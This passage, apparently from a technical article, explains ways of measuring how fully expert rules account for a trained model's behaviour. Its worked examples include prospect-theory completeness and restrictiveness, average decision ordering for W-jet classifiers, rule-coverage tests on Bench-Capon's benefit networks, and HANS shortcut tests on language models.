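The choice of floor can matter just as much. Disappointment aversion is a theory in which people dislike outcomes worse than the sure payment they would have accepted. On 25 lotteries with only gains, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2026) found it 27% complete. Einsiedler got 63% on the same lotteries, mainly because the floor was the midpoint between the two prizes instead of the expected value. The midpoint is a worse guess, so it leaves more room for improvement. Prospect theory,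 which is close to the ceiling, rose only from 95% to 97%.

For a chess network, material alone might be a more informative floor than the average score. Completeness then equals the partial R² that Sasaki and colleagues used, with material in place of the correct rule. If material alone has an R² of 0.50 and all three rules together have 0.70, completeness is 0.20/0.50, or 40%. This would better measure what the coach knows beyond counting pieces.

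### Rules that would fit anything

A high score is weak evidence for a set of rules if they would have scored highly whatever the model did. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) similarly argue that if an economic theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, its fit to the actual data is weak evidence of its relevance.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure how far a theory could have failed. They first decide what behaviour is conceivable, then draw many random examples of it and fit the theory to each one as closely as possible. Restrictiveness is the average error that remains, divided by the average error of a baseline guess on the same random behaviour:

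restrictiveness = E[d(theory, f)] / E[d(baseline, f)]

Here f is a randomly drawn behaviour and d is a measure of distance, such as the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. For the theory, d is the distance at the parameter values that fit f best. Restrictiveness is 0 if the theory can fit any behaviour and 1 if it fits random behaviour no better than the baseline does.

An older measure, by the economist Reinhard Selten, uses the fraction of conceivable behaviour that a theory fits exactly. This can mislead because it ignores how close the theory comes to fitting the rest. For example, if two inputs each have an outcome between 0 and 1, any behaviour is a point in a square. One theory requires the second outcome to be higher than the first, which allows half of the square. Another allows every other cell of a fine grid, which is also half. But every point in the square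 is close to an allowed cell, so the second theory can closely approximate any behaviour. Its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first.

For the lotteries, behaviour counted as conceivable if people's valuations lay between the two prizes and rose when a lottery improved. Prospect theory had a restrictiveness of only 0.28, compared with 0.47 for disappointment aversion, so some of its high completeness is due to flexibility. In a 2020 draft of the same paper, prospect theory was on average 71% complete for random behaviour but 95% complete for real people, so it does seem to capture something about them. The draft also tests a theory that players in games tend to choose actions that do well against a random opponent, but make mistakes. This theory was only 73% complete, but its restrictiveness was 0.93, so it was much less likely to fit real play through flexibility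 alone.

Prospect theory has only three parameters here, but one of them, which describes how the value of money changes with the amount, lowered restrictiveness from 0.49 to 0.29 while raising completeness from 0.91 to 0.95. Counting parameters would not have shown this. Researchers could compare both measures with and without each rule they consider adding to a heuristic set.

To apply the measure to a trained model, a researcher would replace the model's outputs with random ones, refit the surrogate and measure how well it fits them. The result depends heavily on how the random outputs are chosen. If the scores of 100,000 positions were independent random numbers, a weighted sum of three rules would explain about 0.003% of their variance, and its restrictiveness would be almost exactly 1, as it would be for any short formula. A decision tree with a separate branch for every position would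 have a restrictiveness of 0, provided that no two positions shared the same rule values.

A more demanding test would use behaviour that a network could plausibly show, such as the outputs of networks trained on other tasks. Smooth random functions, which Einsiedler uses as a check in the lottery study, are another option.

### Rules as experts hold them

Experts have views about which things matter, how much each one matters and in which direction. Refitting the rules can override their views on size and direction. If someone trained a network to lose at chess as quickly as possible, the coach's three rules might predict its scores quite well after refitting, because the fitting procedure could give material a negative weight, which no coach would recognise.

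Einsiedler, in work dated November 2026, therefore separates two kinds of completeness. Fitted completeness is the measure used so far, which scores the best-fitting version of a theory. Probabilistic completeness starts from a distribution of parameter values that people considered plausible before seeing the data. It draws many versions of the theory from that distribution and averages their errors:

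probabilistic completeness = (naive error − average error of the drawn versions) / (naive error − best achievable error)

Probabilistic completeness can't exceed fitted completeness, and it is negative when the drawn versions predict worse on average than the naive guess. These are the results for the 25 gain lotteries, with the midpoint as the floor:

| Theory | Fitted | Drawn from published estimates | Drawn evenly from the allowed range |
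|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | −0.495 |
| Expected utility theory | 0.616 | 0.521 | −0.209 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | −0.827 |

Expected utility theory and disappointment aversion appear to perform equally well after fitting. But with published parameter values, expected utility theory predicts the answers reasonably well, while disappointment aversion does no better than the midpoint guess. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the published estimates for prospect theory and expected utility theory come partly from a review of 166 papers that includes the source of these lotteries.

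Some of the loss comes from disagreement among the drawn versions. Prospect theory scores −0.495 when its parameters are drawn evenly, but the average of those versions' predictions scores 0.811. The same can happen with a panel of experts. If a network scores a position at 0.4 and two coaches predict 0.2 and 0.6, each coach has a squared error of 0.04, although their average matches the network's score exactly. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to test a typical coach or the panel's average.

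In the invented chess table, the coach's own weights correspond to probabilistic completeness and the refitted weights to fitted completeness. Probabilistic completeness is the relevant figure for someone who wants to predict a network's behaviour from what experts already know, since refitting requires a large sample of the network's outputs. Fitted completeness shows whether a weighted sum of the coach's rules could describe the network, given the right weights.

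Committing to weights in advance also makes a theory much more restrictive. On Einsiedler's different scale for restrictiveness, the formulas of prospect theory and disappointment aversion alone score 0.140 and 0.281. Both score 0.956 with their published parameter values included, although that figure depends partly on how the measure combines formula and values. Greater flexibility then no longer explains why prospect theory predicts better. For the same reason, an R² of 0.55 with weights the coach wrote down beforehand can be stronger evidence of shared judgement than 0.70 after refitting.

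## Comparing decisions case by case: a study from particle physics

R² compares the values of two sets of outputs. With a classifier, the exact values often don't matter, because people only use the scores to put inputs above some threshold in one class and those below it in the other. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) therefore compared a network with a set of expert rules by checking whether the two rank pairs of inputs in the same order. They found that two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about a noticeable share of cases.

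### Recognising W bosons

The Large Hadron Collider collides protons, and many of the collisions produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. An ordinary jet starts from a single quark or gluon. A W boson, a heavy and very short-lived particle, can decay into two quarks, and if it was moving fast enough, their sprays overlap and look like one jet, called a W jet. The energy of a W jet tends to lie in two clumps and its mass tends to be close to that of the W boson (80.4 GeV), which helps to identify it.

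Physicists have designed many quantities that summarise a jet, and Faucett and colleagues used six of them as their heuristic set. One is the jet's mass, four are ratios that describe how the energy is spread over pairs and triples of points, and the last compares how well two clumps describe the jet with how well one does. A small neural network combined the six into a single score. The model to be explained was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, which received each jet as a 32-by-32-cell picture of where particles had deposited energy. Both classifiers learned from simulated collisions, where the origin of every jet is known. The data contained five million jets, half of them W jets.

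The AUC here is the chance that a random W jet scores higher than a random ordinary jet. It was 0.898 for mass alone, 0.9504 for the six quantities together and 0.9531 for the convolutional network. The difference of 0.0027 between the network and the six quantities is small, but it is about nine times its statistical uncertainty. The AUC values don't show whether the network does what the six quantities do, only slightly better, or does something different that works about as well.

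### Average decision ordering

To find out, Faucett and colleagues introduced average decision ordering, or ADO. It is the probability that two classifiers rank a randomly chosen pair, one W jet and one ordinary jet, the same way. For classifiers f and g and a pair x and x′, the test is whether

(f(x) − f(x′)) · (g(x) − g(x′))

is positive. If it is, both give the higher score to the same jet and the pair counts as 1. If it is negative, they disagree and the pair counts as 0. ADO is the average over all pairs. It is 1 if the classifiers always agree and 0.5 if their rankings are unrelated. A value below 0.5 means that one classifier tends to reverse the other, and since anyone can turn a score upside down, the researchers replace such a value by 1 − ADO.

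Take two W jets, W1 and W2, and two ordinary jets, J1 and J2. Suppose the six quantities score them at 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, in that order, and the network scores them at 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. There are four mixed pairs:

| Pair | Six quantities | Network | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and J1 | right | right | yes |
| W1 and J2 | right | wrong | no |
| W2 and J1 | wrong | right | no |
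| W2 and J2 | right | right | yes |

Each classifier ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. They agree on two pairs, so the ADO is 0.5. If both had misranked the same pair, both AUCs would still be 0.75 but the ADO would be 1, because ADO, like fidelity, counts agreement whether or not it is correct.

ADO is closely related to Kendall's tau, an older measure of how closely two rankings agree. *Visualizing Classifier Adjacency Relations* (2021) uses tau to compare systems that recognise speakers by their voices. Tau counts every pair of inputs, while ADO counts only pairs from different classes. Two classifiers can therefore have an ADO of 1 and still disagree about which of two W jets looks more typical.

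The ADO between the six quantities and the network was 0.971. With random guessing as the floor, the completeness of the six quantities depends a good deal on the measure:

- by AUC, (0.9504 − 0.5) / (0.9531 − 0.5) = 99.4%
- by ADO, (0.971 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 94.2%

The first figure shows that the six quantities achieve nearly all of the network's accuracy. The second figure, which concerns the network's decisions, leaves roughly ten times as much unaccounted for.

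Together, the two measures show how often each classifier was right when they disagreed. The classifiers disagreed on 2.9% of pairs, and in each of those exactly one of them was right. The network's AUC is higher by 0.27 percentage points, so it must have been right in about 1.6% of all pairs where the six quantities were wrong, and wrong in about 1.3% where they were right. The network was therefore right in only 55% of the disagreements. The AUC gap reflects only the difference between the 1.6% and the 1.3%, while ADO depends on their sum.

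Even 94.2% may overstate the agreement, because random guessing is a very low baseline for two good classifiers. If their mistakes were independent, they would still both be right or both be wrong on 90.8% of pairs (0.9504 × 0.9531 + 0.0496 × 0.0469). The observed 97.1% is 68% of the way from 90.8% to perfect agreement. This 68% is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, applied to pairs of jets.

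These figures might also understate how well the six quantities account for the network's behaviour. Faucett and colleagues trained their six-quantity classifier to recognise W jets rather than to match the network's scores. A surrogate fitted to those scores might well have agreed with the network more often. ADO also counts all reversals equally. If one classifier scores two jets at 0.801 and 0.800 and the other scores them at 0.800 and 0.801, the pair counts as a full disagreement, although each classifier gives the two jets nearly equal scores.

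### Searching for the missing quantity

The accuracy gap suggested that the six quantities lacked something useful, so the researchers searched for a formula that would supply it. Their candidates were energy flow polynomials, a family of formulas that physicists had already developed for describing jets. Each formula takes every combination of a few points in the jet, multiplies together the points' shares of the jet's momentum and the angles between them, and adds up the results. One of the simplest is

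Σ z_a · z_b · θ_ab²

where z_a is the share of momentum at point a and θ_ab is the angle between points a and b. It is large when much of the momentum lies far apart, and it closely follows the jet's mass. By varying the number of points, the angles involved and the powers, Faucett and colleagues obtained 7,545 different candidates.

The researchers first isolated the pairs that the six quantities and the network ranked differently. There were more than six trillion pairs in all, so they worked with a random sample of 50 million. They then computed each candidate's ADO with the network on only the disputed pairs. A candidate that agreed with the network on all of them would have made up for everything the six quantities missed. The best one agreed on 62%. The researchers added it to the six and trained a new classifier on all seven. A longer search repeats the process with the pairs that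 the new classifier and the network still rank differently, until the ADO stops rising. Ranking the candidates requires no training, so it is practical to try thousands of them.

The winning formula was

Σ z_a² · z_b² · z_c² · z_d² · √(θ_ab · θ_bc · θ_ac · θ_ad)

which, according to the paper, nobody in the field had considered before. Squaring the momentum shares gives extra weight to the most energetic particles. The table compares the result with other sets of inputs:

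| Inputs to the classifier | AUC | ADO with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | 0.898 | 0.807 |
| Six quantities | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| Six quantities and the winning formula | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and seven formulas found by the search | 0.9528 | 0.974 |
| Mass, momentum and 486 formulas | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| Raw image (the network itself) | 0.9531 | 1 |

The seventh quantity closed the accuracy gap to within the statistical uncertainty, but the ADO hardly changed. The two classifiers now performed equally well but still ranked about 3% of pairs differently, and each was right in about half of those. A researcher who looked only at AUC would have concluded that the seven quantities captured what the network had learned. Faucett and colleagues take the remaining disagreement to mean that the network uses information that the seven quantities don't capture.

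The ranking also doesn't show that the network computes the winning formula, because the third-placed candidate agreed with the network almost as often. That candidate was the number of particles in the jet (in these images, the number of cells with any energy), which physicists have long used to tell quark jets from gluon jets. It agreed with the network on 62.05% of the disputed pairs, compared with 62.07% for the winner, and raised the AUC to 0.9525. The researchers say that differences this small in the ranking mean little. They tentatively suggest that the winning formula describes W jets better and the particle count describes ordinary jets better, and that either improvement helps to separate the two. Finding out which of them the network relies on, if either, would require intervening on the network.

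In a second experiment, the researchers started with only the jet's mass and momentum and used the search to add formulas one at a time. After seven rounds, the AUC had risen from 0.9119 to 0.9528. The ADO had risen to 0.974 from a starting value that the paper gives as 0.915 in one place and 0.926 in another. The chosen formulas were very different from the ratios physicists had designed for this task, yet they agreed with the network slightly more often. So even if one set of rules scores highly, a very different set may score just as well.

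The network was also useful for guiding the search. When the researchers repeated the search using the true labels instead, taking pairs that the current quantities ranked wrongly and choosing the formula that ranked most of them correctly, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some ordinary jets look more like W jets than some real W jets do, and no classifier could rank those pairs correctly. These pairs make up a growing share of the remaining errors as the search goes on, and they distort the choice of the next formula. A search guided by the network excludes most of them, because a good network also ranks them wrongly.

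Faucett and colleagues point out that their search is greedy. It picks the best single addition each time, so it can miss two quantities that are useless separately but informative together. They accept this because they want quantities that mean something individually. They also tried a more thorough search, which trains a new classifier for every candidate before choosing. It matched the network's AUC with six formulas instead of seven, but even with the list cut to 486 candidates, it was still in its first round when the guided search ended.

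If a search fails, the candidates may be the wrong ones, or the network's strategy may be a complicated combination of them. For example, four of the six original quantities are ratios of formulas in the family, and the search might not have found them because it doesn't try ratios. The researchers would not have closed the gap here if they had considered only the kind of formula theorists prefer. Theorists prefer formulas whose value stays the same when a particle splits into two that fly in the same direction, because they can calculate these reliably. Squared momentum shares don't have this property: if a particle with a share of 0.2 splits into two with 0.1 each, the sum of squares falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The best candidate that met the theorists' standard ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507.

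### Later uses of the method

Other groups of physicists soon applied the guided search to new tasks, with mixed results. The cleanest success was in telling electrons from jets that resemble them, reported in *Learning to Identify Electrons* (Collado, Howard and colleagues, 2020). A classifier using seven standard quantities had an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.972 for a convolutional network. Adding one formula raised its AUC to 0.970. Again the formula wasn't unique, because a search that included formulas of the kind theorists avoid chose a different one and also reached 0.970.

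A network's decisions were much harder to account for with semi-visible jets, hypothetical jets in which some of the particles are dark matter and escape the detector. *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson, 2022) compared 15 existing quantities with a network in six simulated scenarios. In one of them, the quantities and the network had almost the same AUC (0.808 and 0.806), but the ADO was only 0.844, meaning they disagreed on almost one pair in six. Corrected for chance as before, their agreement was about 50%, compared with 68% for the W jets.

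In four of the scenarios the network was more accurate, and the guided search closed only the smallest of the gaps. To find out whether the search or the list of candidates was at fault, the researchers trained a new classifier for every candidate. This much slower search left gaps of a similar size, which suggests that the list was at fault. Much of the missing information seemed to come from the least energetic particles in the jet, because the gap usually shrank when the researchers removed more of them. In one scenario, a gap of 0.021 remained even with the most particles removed. Adding 200 formulas reduced it only to 0.010, and 200 formulas are too many to summarise a jet that contains 60 particles on average.

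The method can also give different results for simulated and real data. Muons are heavier relatives of the electron, and physicists want to separate those that come from decaying W or Z bosons from those produced inside jets. In simulations, *Learning to Isolate Muons* (2021) matched a network's performance by adding formulas, but only after widening the search to include a kind that theorists avoid. Witkowski, Nachman and Whiteson (2023), in *Learning to Isolate Muons in Data*, then trained a network on real collisions. Adding a single formula could again match the network's performance, but the formulas that worked weren't the ones found in simulation. An account of what a network has learned may therefore hold only for networks trained on the same kind of data.

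Bradshaw, Chang and Ostdiek (2022), in *Creating Simple, Interpretable Anomaly Detectors for New Physics in Jet Substructure*, extended the method from classifiers to a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures of ordinary jets. A jet that the network reconstructs badly counts as anomalous. ADO here is the share of pairs of ordinary jets for which the network and a surrogate agree on which jet is more anomalous. Unlike in the W study, the researchers fitted the surrogates to the network's own output. Surrogates using only mass and momentum agreed with the network on about 72% of pairs, and adding up to 14 formulas raised this to 83%.

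To estimate how high the agreement could go, they also trained a surrogate on all 102 candidate formulas at once. It did only slightly better, so most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from the limits of the candidate list. Even so, the surrogates detected seven of eight kinds of unusual jet at least as well as the original network, measured by AUC.

A surrogate trained on every candidate can do worse than one trained on a few, so its score is not always a safe upper bound. In *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022) trained classifiers to pick out jets from top quarks. They measured how many ordinary jets a classifier rejects for each one it lets through, with the threshold set to accept 30% of the top jets. A network trained on all of their more than 7,000 formulas scored 844. One trained on three basic quantities and nine well-chosen formulas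 scored about 1,249, presumably because the useless inputs had made the larger set harder to train on.

Das and colleagues chose their formulas with a different measure of statistical dependence, and needed fewer of them than an ADO-guided search did. Their method worked equally well whether it was guided by the true labels or by a network. On the original W jets, it achieved a higher AUC than the convolutional network without using that network. This makes it a better way to build an accurate classifier. But a formula chosen from the labels alone provides evidence about jets, and little about how a particular network classifies them.

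In more recent work, *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) studies how a network arranges jets in its internal representation and relates this to familiar quantities such as mass. The older study is still cited, for example in *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks* (2026). Its warning about AUC also matters when choosing a classifier. *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging* (Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou) finds that choosing by a single performance score can favour a jet classifier that depends more heavily on the physics model behind its training data.

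### How often two copies of a network would agree

The calculation of 94.2% uses perfect agreement as the ceiling. That is right for one particular network, since its scores contain no noise. But training typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two copies trained on the same data will not rank every pair alike. If the aim is to find out what networks learn about W jets, no set of rules should be expected to match rankings that result from chance in one copy's training, and the ADO between copies would be a more realistic ceiling.

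The W study doesn't report how often two copies of the network agree, and this matters a lot. If two copies agreed on 98% of pairs, the six quantities would achieve (0.971 − 0.5) / (0.98 − 0.5), or 98%, of the agreement above chance that one copy has with another. If the copies agreed on 99.9%, this share would stay at about 94%, and the six quantities would be missing something the network learns every time it is trained.

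A stable AUC can't replace this measurement, because two copies with the same AUC can misrank different pairs. If both have an AUC of 0.9531, each misranks 4.69% of pairs. Their ADO is 1 if they misrank the same pairs. If they misrank entirely different pairs, it is 0.906, which is lower than the agreement between the network and the six quantities.

The classifier trained on 486 formulas along with mass and momentum was at least as accurate as the network, so it can't have lacked much useful information, but its ADO with the network was only 0.978. If that is roughly the highest ADO a separately trained classifier can reach, the six quantities achieve 98.5% of the maximum. But this classifier differs from the convolutional network in design and inputs, and two separately trained copies of the network might agree more often.

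Chance also affects the surrogate and the search. When Das and colleagues trained a classifier ten times on the same nine formulas, its rejection score of 1,249 varied by about 43. They also ran their whole search five times. Every run chose the same first six formulas, but each chose a different ninth formula. The early choices are therefore much better candidates for a missing rule than the later ones.

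A researcher could measure the ceiling directly by training the network five times and computing the ADO for each of the ten pairs of copies. Doing the same for the classifier built on the rules would show how much of the disagreement comes from that classifier's own training. Someone who relies on one particular copy should still use a ceiling of 1, because what that copy learned by chance will affect its decisions as much as anything else it learned.

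## Testing rule by rule what the model has learned

For some tasks, experts know the exact rules that determine the right answer. For example, the law sets out the conditions that determine whether someone qualifies for a welfare benefit. Researchers can then start from the rules and measure coverage, the share of them that a trained network has learned. They can measure it in the network's decisions, as in the studies below, or look for the rules in its activations.

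High overall agreement between a network and a set of rules does not show that the network has learned every rule, so each rule needs its own test. When the rules define the right answer, the network's accuracy is also the rules' fidelity, which is how often they match the network's output. In a 1993 legal experiment, networks agreed with a set of six rules about 99% of the time, even though two of the rules had little effect on their output.

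### Six conditions for a benefit

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

1. Age: at least 60 for a woman or 65 for a man.
2. Contributions: paid in at least four of the last five years.
3. Marriage: the patient is the claimant's spouse.
4. Residence: the claimant is not absent from the UK.
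5. Capital: no more than £3,000.
6. Distance: under 50 miles from the hospital for an in-patient's spouse, but 50 miles or more for an out-patient's.

A program generated 2,400 claims for training, half of them eligible. It made the other 1,200 fail on one of six conditions, such as age or contributions, with 200 claims for each, and filled in their remaining details at random. It also gave every claim 52 irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, which classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of new claims correctly.

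Bench-Capon then tested the age condition by itself, using claims that met the other five conditions and varying the age from 0 to 100 for both sexes. A network that had learned the condition would start accepting women at 60 and men at 65. Two of the networks accepted claimants of almost any age. The third network's decisions depended somewhat on age, but it accepted people who were far too young, and the ages at which it started accepting men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied the distance, all three networks accepted almost everyone.

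### Why ignoring a rule can cost so little

Suppose that half the claims are eligible and that the ineligible ones fail each of the six conditions independently with probability one half. There are 64 equally likely combinations of met and failed conditions, and 63 of them make a claim ineligible. A network that ignores only distance errs on just one of those 63, where a claim fails on distance but meets the other five conditions. It therefore misjudges 1.6% of ineligible claims and 0.8% of all claims, so its accuracy is 99.2%.

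More generally, a network that ignores k of n conditions errs on this share of ineligible claims:

(2ᵏ − 1) / (2ⁿ − 1)

Ignoring two of the six still gives an accuracy of 97.6%, and ignoring three gives 94.4%.

Neglecting conditions reduced accuracy less than this in Bench-Capon's dataset. Only 400 of the 1,200 ineligible claims were designed to fail one of the two neglected conditions. He estimated that each of the other four conditions would rule out half of the claims still remaining, leaving 25 mistakes in 2,400 claims, or just under 99% accuracy.

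A network can also have high coverage but lower accuracy. For example, a network might apply all six conditions but misjudge each one at random 3% of the time. It would accept an eligible claim only if it judged all six correctly, which would happen 83% of the time (0.97⁶). In the example with 64 combinations, its accuracy would be about 91.5%, well below that of the network that has never learned the distance condition.

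### Dedicated test sets and better training data

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method. The researcher first confirms that the network is accurate on ordinary cases, then tests each rule of interest separately, much as programmers test software one component at a time. In the test set for a given rule, every case satisfies all the other rules, so that rule alone decides the answer.

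They also tried a remedy that Bench-Capon had used, which was to train on claims where each ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition. The table shows the average accuracy of networks with one hidden layer over 50 repetitions:

| Training claims | Ordinary claims | Single-failure claims | Only age and sex vary | Only distance and patient type vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
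| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The scores on the dedicated sets mean little without the score a network would get by giving every claim the same answer. Half the claims in the distance set are eligible, so the 50.1% score there matches what a network would get by accepting every claim. In the age set, rejecting every claim would score 57.5%, better than the 52.1% in the first row. On single-failure claims, a network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would score 83.3%. These networks scored 72.4%, so they made mistakes on the other conditions too.

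The networks had little chance to learn the age condition from the ordinary training data. Judging by the ranges Steging and colleagues drew their values from, a set of 2,400 ordinary claims contains on average one or two in which age is the sole reason for rejection, whereas a single-failure set of the same size contains 200. The same ranges imply that a network that ignored age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would get about 99.8% of ordinary claims right. The 99.8% in the third row is therefore no evidence that a network has learned more than four of the six conditions.

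In the small-data comparison, the network that had learned more of the rules was less accurate on ordinary claims (96.1% versus 99.0%), so choosing between the two by that accuracy would have favoured the network that had learned fewer of them.

A score on a dedicated set can also fail to show what kind of mistake a network makes. After retraining, Bench-Capon's networks separated men and women by the correct five years, but accepted both 15 years too early. A network with this mistake would still score 85% on the age set that Steging and colleagues later built. They therefore also plotted the networks' output against age. After training on 50,000 single-failure claims, the output switched at the right ages.

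With four of the conditions and all the irrelevant numbers removed, networks learned age and distance almost perfectly from either kind of training data. Ignoring either of these two conditions would have noticeably lowered accuracy, because by the formula above it causes errors on a third of ineligible claims.

A list of important inputs cannot replace these tests. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, the same researchers applied SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, to a network trained on 50,000 ordinary claims. SHAP gave high importance to distance and patient type, which were the right inputs, but did not show that the network combined them wrongly. Such networks scored only 64% when those two inputs decided the answer.

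### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also tested real rules, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair damage they have caused. They wrote the law as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 cases. One condition is that the act is imputable to the person, and any of three grounds, such as fault, is enough to meet it. The condition fails only when none of the three grounds holds, which is one in eight combinations.

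Networks trained on examples of every possible case were almost perfect. Others were trained on only 500 examples, covering about 35% of the possible cases, and still scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. On the set that isolated imputability they scored 91% to 94%, not much better than the 87.5% they would have got by always finding a duty to repair.

According to the paper, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. Their accuracy on the set implies a lower figure, about 68%, but by either figure they mostly ignored the condition. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 lack one solely because the act was not imputable, so a network that ignored imputability completely would still score 99.1% on the ordinary test.

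All these experiments used clean, artificial data. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023) generated court cases from legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which concerns fair trials. Tailoring the training data could improve both the networks' performance and how well they learned the rules, even when the data was small, inconsistent or incomplete.

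### When a heuristic and the correct rule disagree

A dedicated test can also reveal that a model has learned a wrong rule in place of the right one, if it uses inputs on which the two rules disagree, like the near ties in the study of length comparisons. A well-known example is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test whether language models can tell if one sentence implies another.

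"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could classify this pair correctly by using the grammar, or by predicting "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. In MNLI, a standard training set for deciding whether one sentence implies another, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that supported this word-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradicted it. They then generated 30,000 new sentence pairs for a test set called HANS. The heuristic, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of these pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" contains all the words of "The actor paid the judge" but does not imply it.

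McCoy and colleagues tested four models on HANS, including BERT, then among the best at this task. All four were almost always right on the half where the heuristic gives the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the half where it gives the wrong one. Averaging the two halves hides this difference. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) repeated the test with BERT, which scored 52% overall, close to the result of guessing, but answered yes to 94.7% of the pairs. People whom McCoy and colleagues recruited online also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves.

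Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data largely solved the problem for most of the models. But it didn't always teach them the general rule. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT got 0% on passive sentences whose answer was yes. The added examples did include many passives whose answer was no, so BERT may have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, answering no to passives.

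BERT still fails HANS when trained in the usual way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 1% to 10% accuracy on the pairs where the heuristics are wrong. But *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that larger models rely much less on word overlap. By 2025, according to Min and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without any special training, compared with 91% on MNLI.

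Later models do very well on some similar tests. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) used arguments whose validity could conflict with their believability. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Two small Llama models followed believability more closely than validity.

A heuristic may show up only when the inputs are hard. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models who did what in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Some sentences were plausible, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", while others had the same grammar but described unlikely events. With one or two nested clauses, models answering without a reasoning mode did about equally well on both kinds. With six, they did over nine percentage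 points better on the plausible ones, a reliance on plausibility that tests using only simple sentences would not have revealed.

A dedicated test also needs cases where the rule does not apply. Most language models recommend walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model could get this right just by preferring to drive. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change reverses the right answer, and tested ten models in versions from July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the unstated requirement in 100% of its answers when the requirement applied, but also acted on it in 18% of its answers when it did not apply. The figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by the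 first figure alone, but fourth by the difference between the two.

A model can also learn a rule as one consideration among several. Li and colleagues varied the distance to a car wash and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving. The preference for walking fell with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car should have ruled out walking at any distance, but it only reduced the preference by a roughly constant amount. One of the seven models recommended driving to the car wash, but mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place.

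### What dedicated tests can miss

Each test set checks only a rule that someone has thought of. Bench-Capon could see that his networks had neglected two conditions because he had written all six. An expert who knew only the other four might have tested those, seen 99% accuracy and concluded that the list was complete. A network could also pass a test for every known rule and still follow another, for example by giving weight to one of the irrelevant numbers.

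Isolating a rule can also produce cases unlike anything in the training data. Bench-Capon's age test included small children who were married and had paid four years of contributions. His training data also used random ages, so it included such claimants. A network trained on real claims would have seen no such cases, so its outputs for them would be poor evidence of how it classifies people close to pension age.

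How much a failed test matters in practice depends on the cases the network will be used on. Bench-Capon argued that if people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, real ineligible claims will tend to fail only one or two conditions. He did not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions. But if he was right, his first networks would have been much less accurate in use than the 99% they scored in testing, because they scored only 72% to 77% on claims that failed a single condition.

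## Whether expert concepts inside the network suffice to reproduce its output

Suppose probes can read material, mobility and king safety from one layer of a chess network. Those readings may hold everything the network needs to score a position, or only a small part of it. One way to find out is to keep the readings, discard everything else in the layer, and see how well the rest of the network still works. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a completeness score in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*.

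### Computing the score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations for many inputs.
2. Represent each concept as a direction in that layer, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. A linear probe trained to separate examples with the concept from examples without it supplies such a list.
3. For each input, multiply the activations by the weights and add up the results. This projection is the input's concept score. Yeh and colleagues set scores below a threshold to zero, because a low value only means that the concept is absent, and then rescaled the rest.
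4. Train a small network to turn the concept scores back into a full set of activations, while the original network stays fixed.
5. Feed the rebuilt activations into the remaining layers and record how often the final answer is correct.

The completeness score is then

η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

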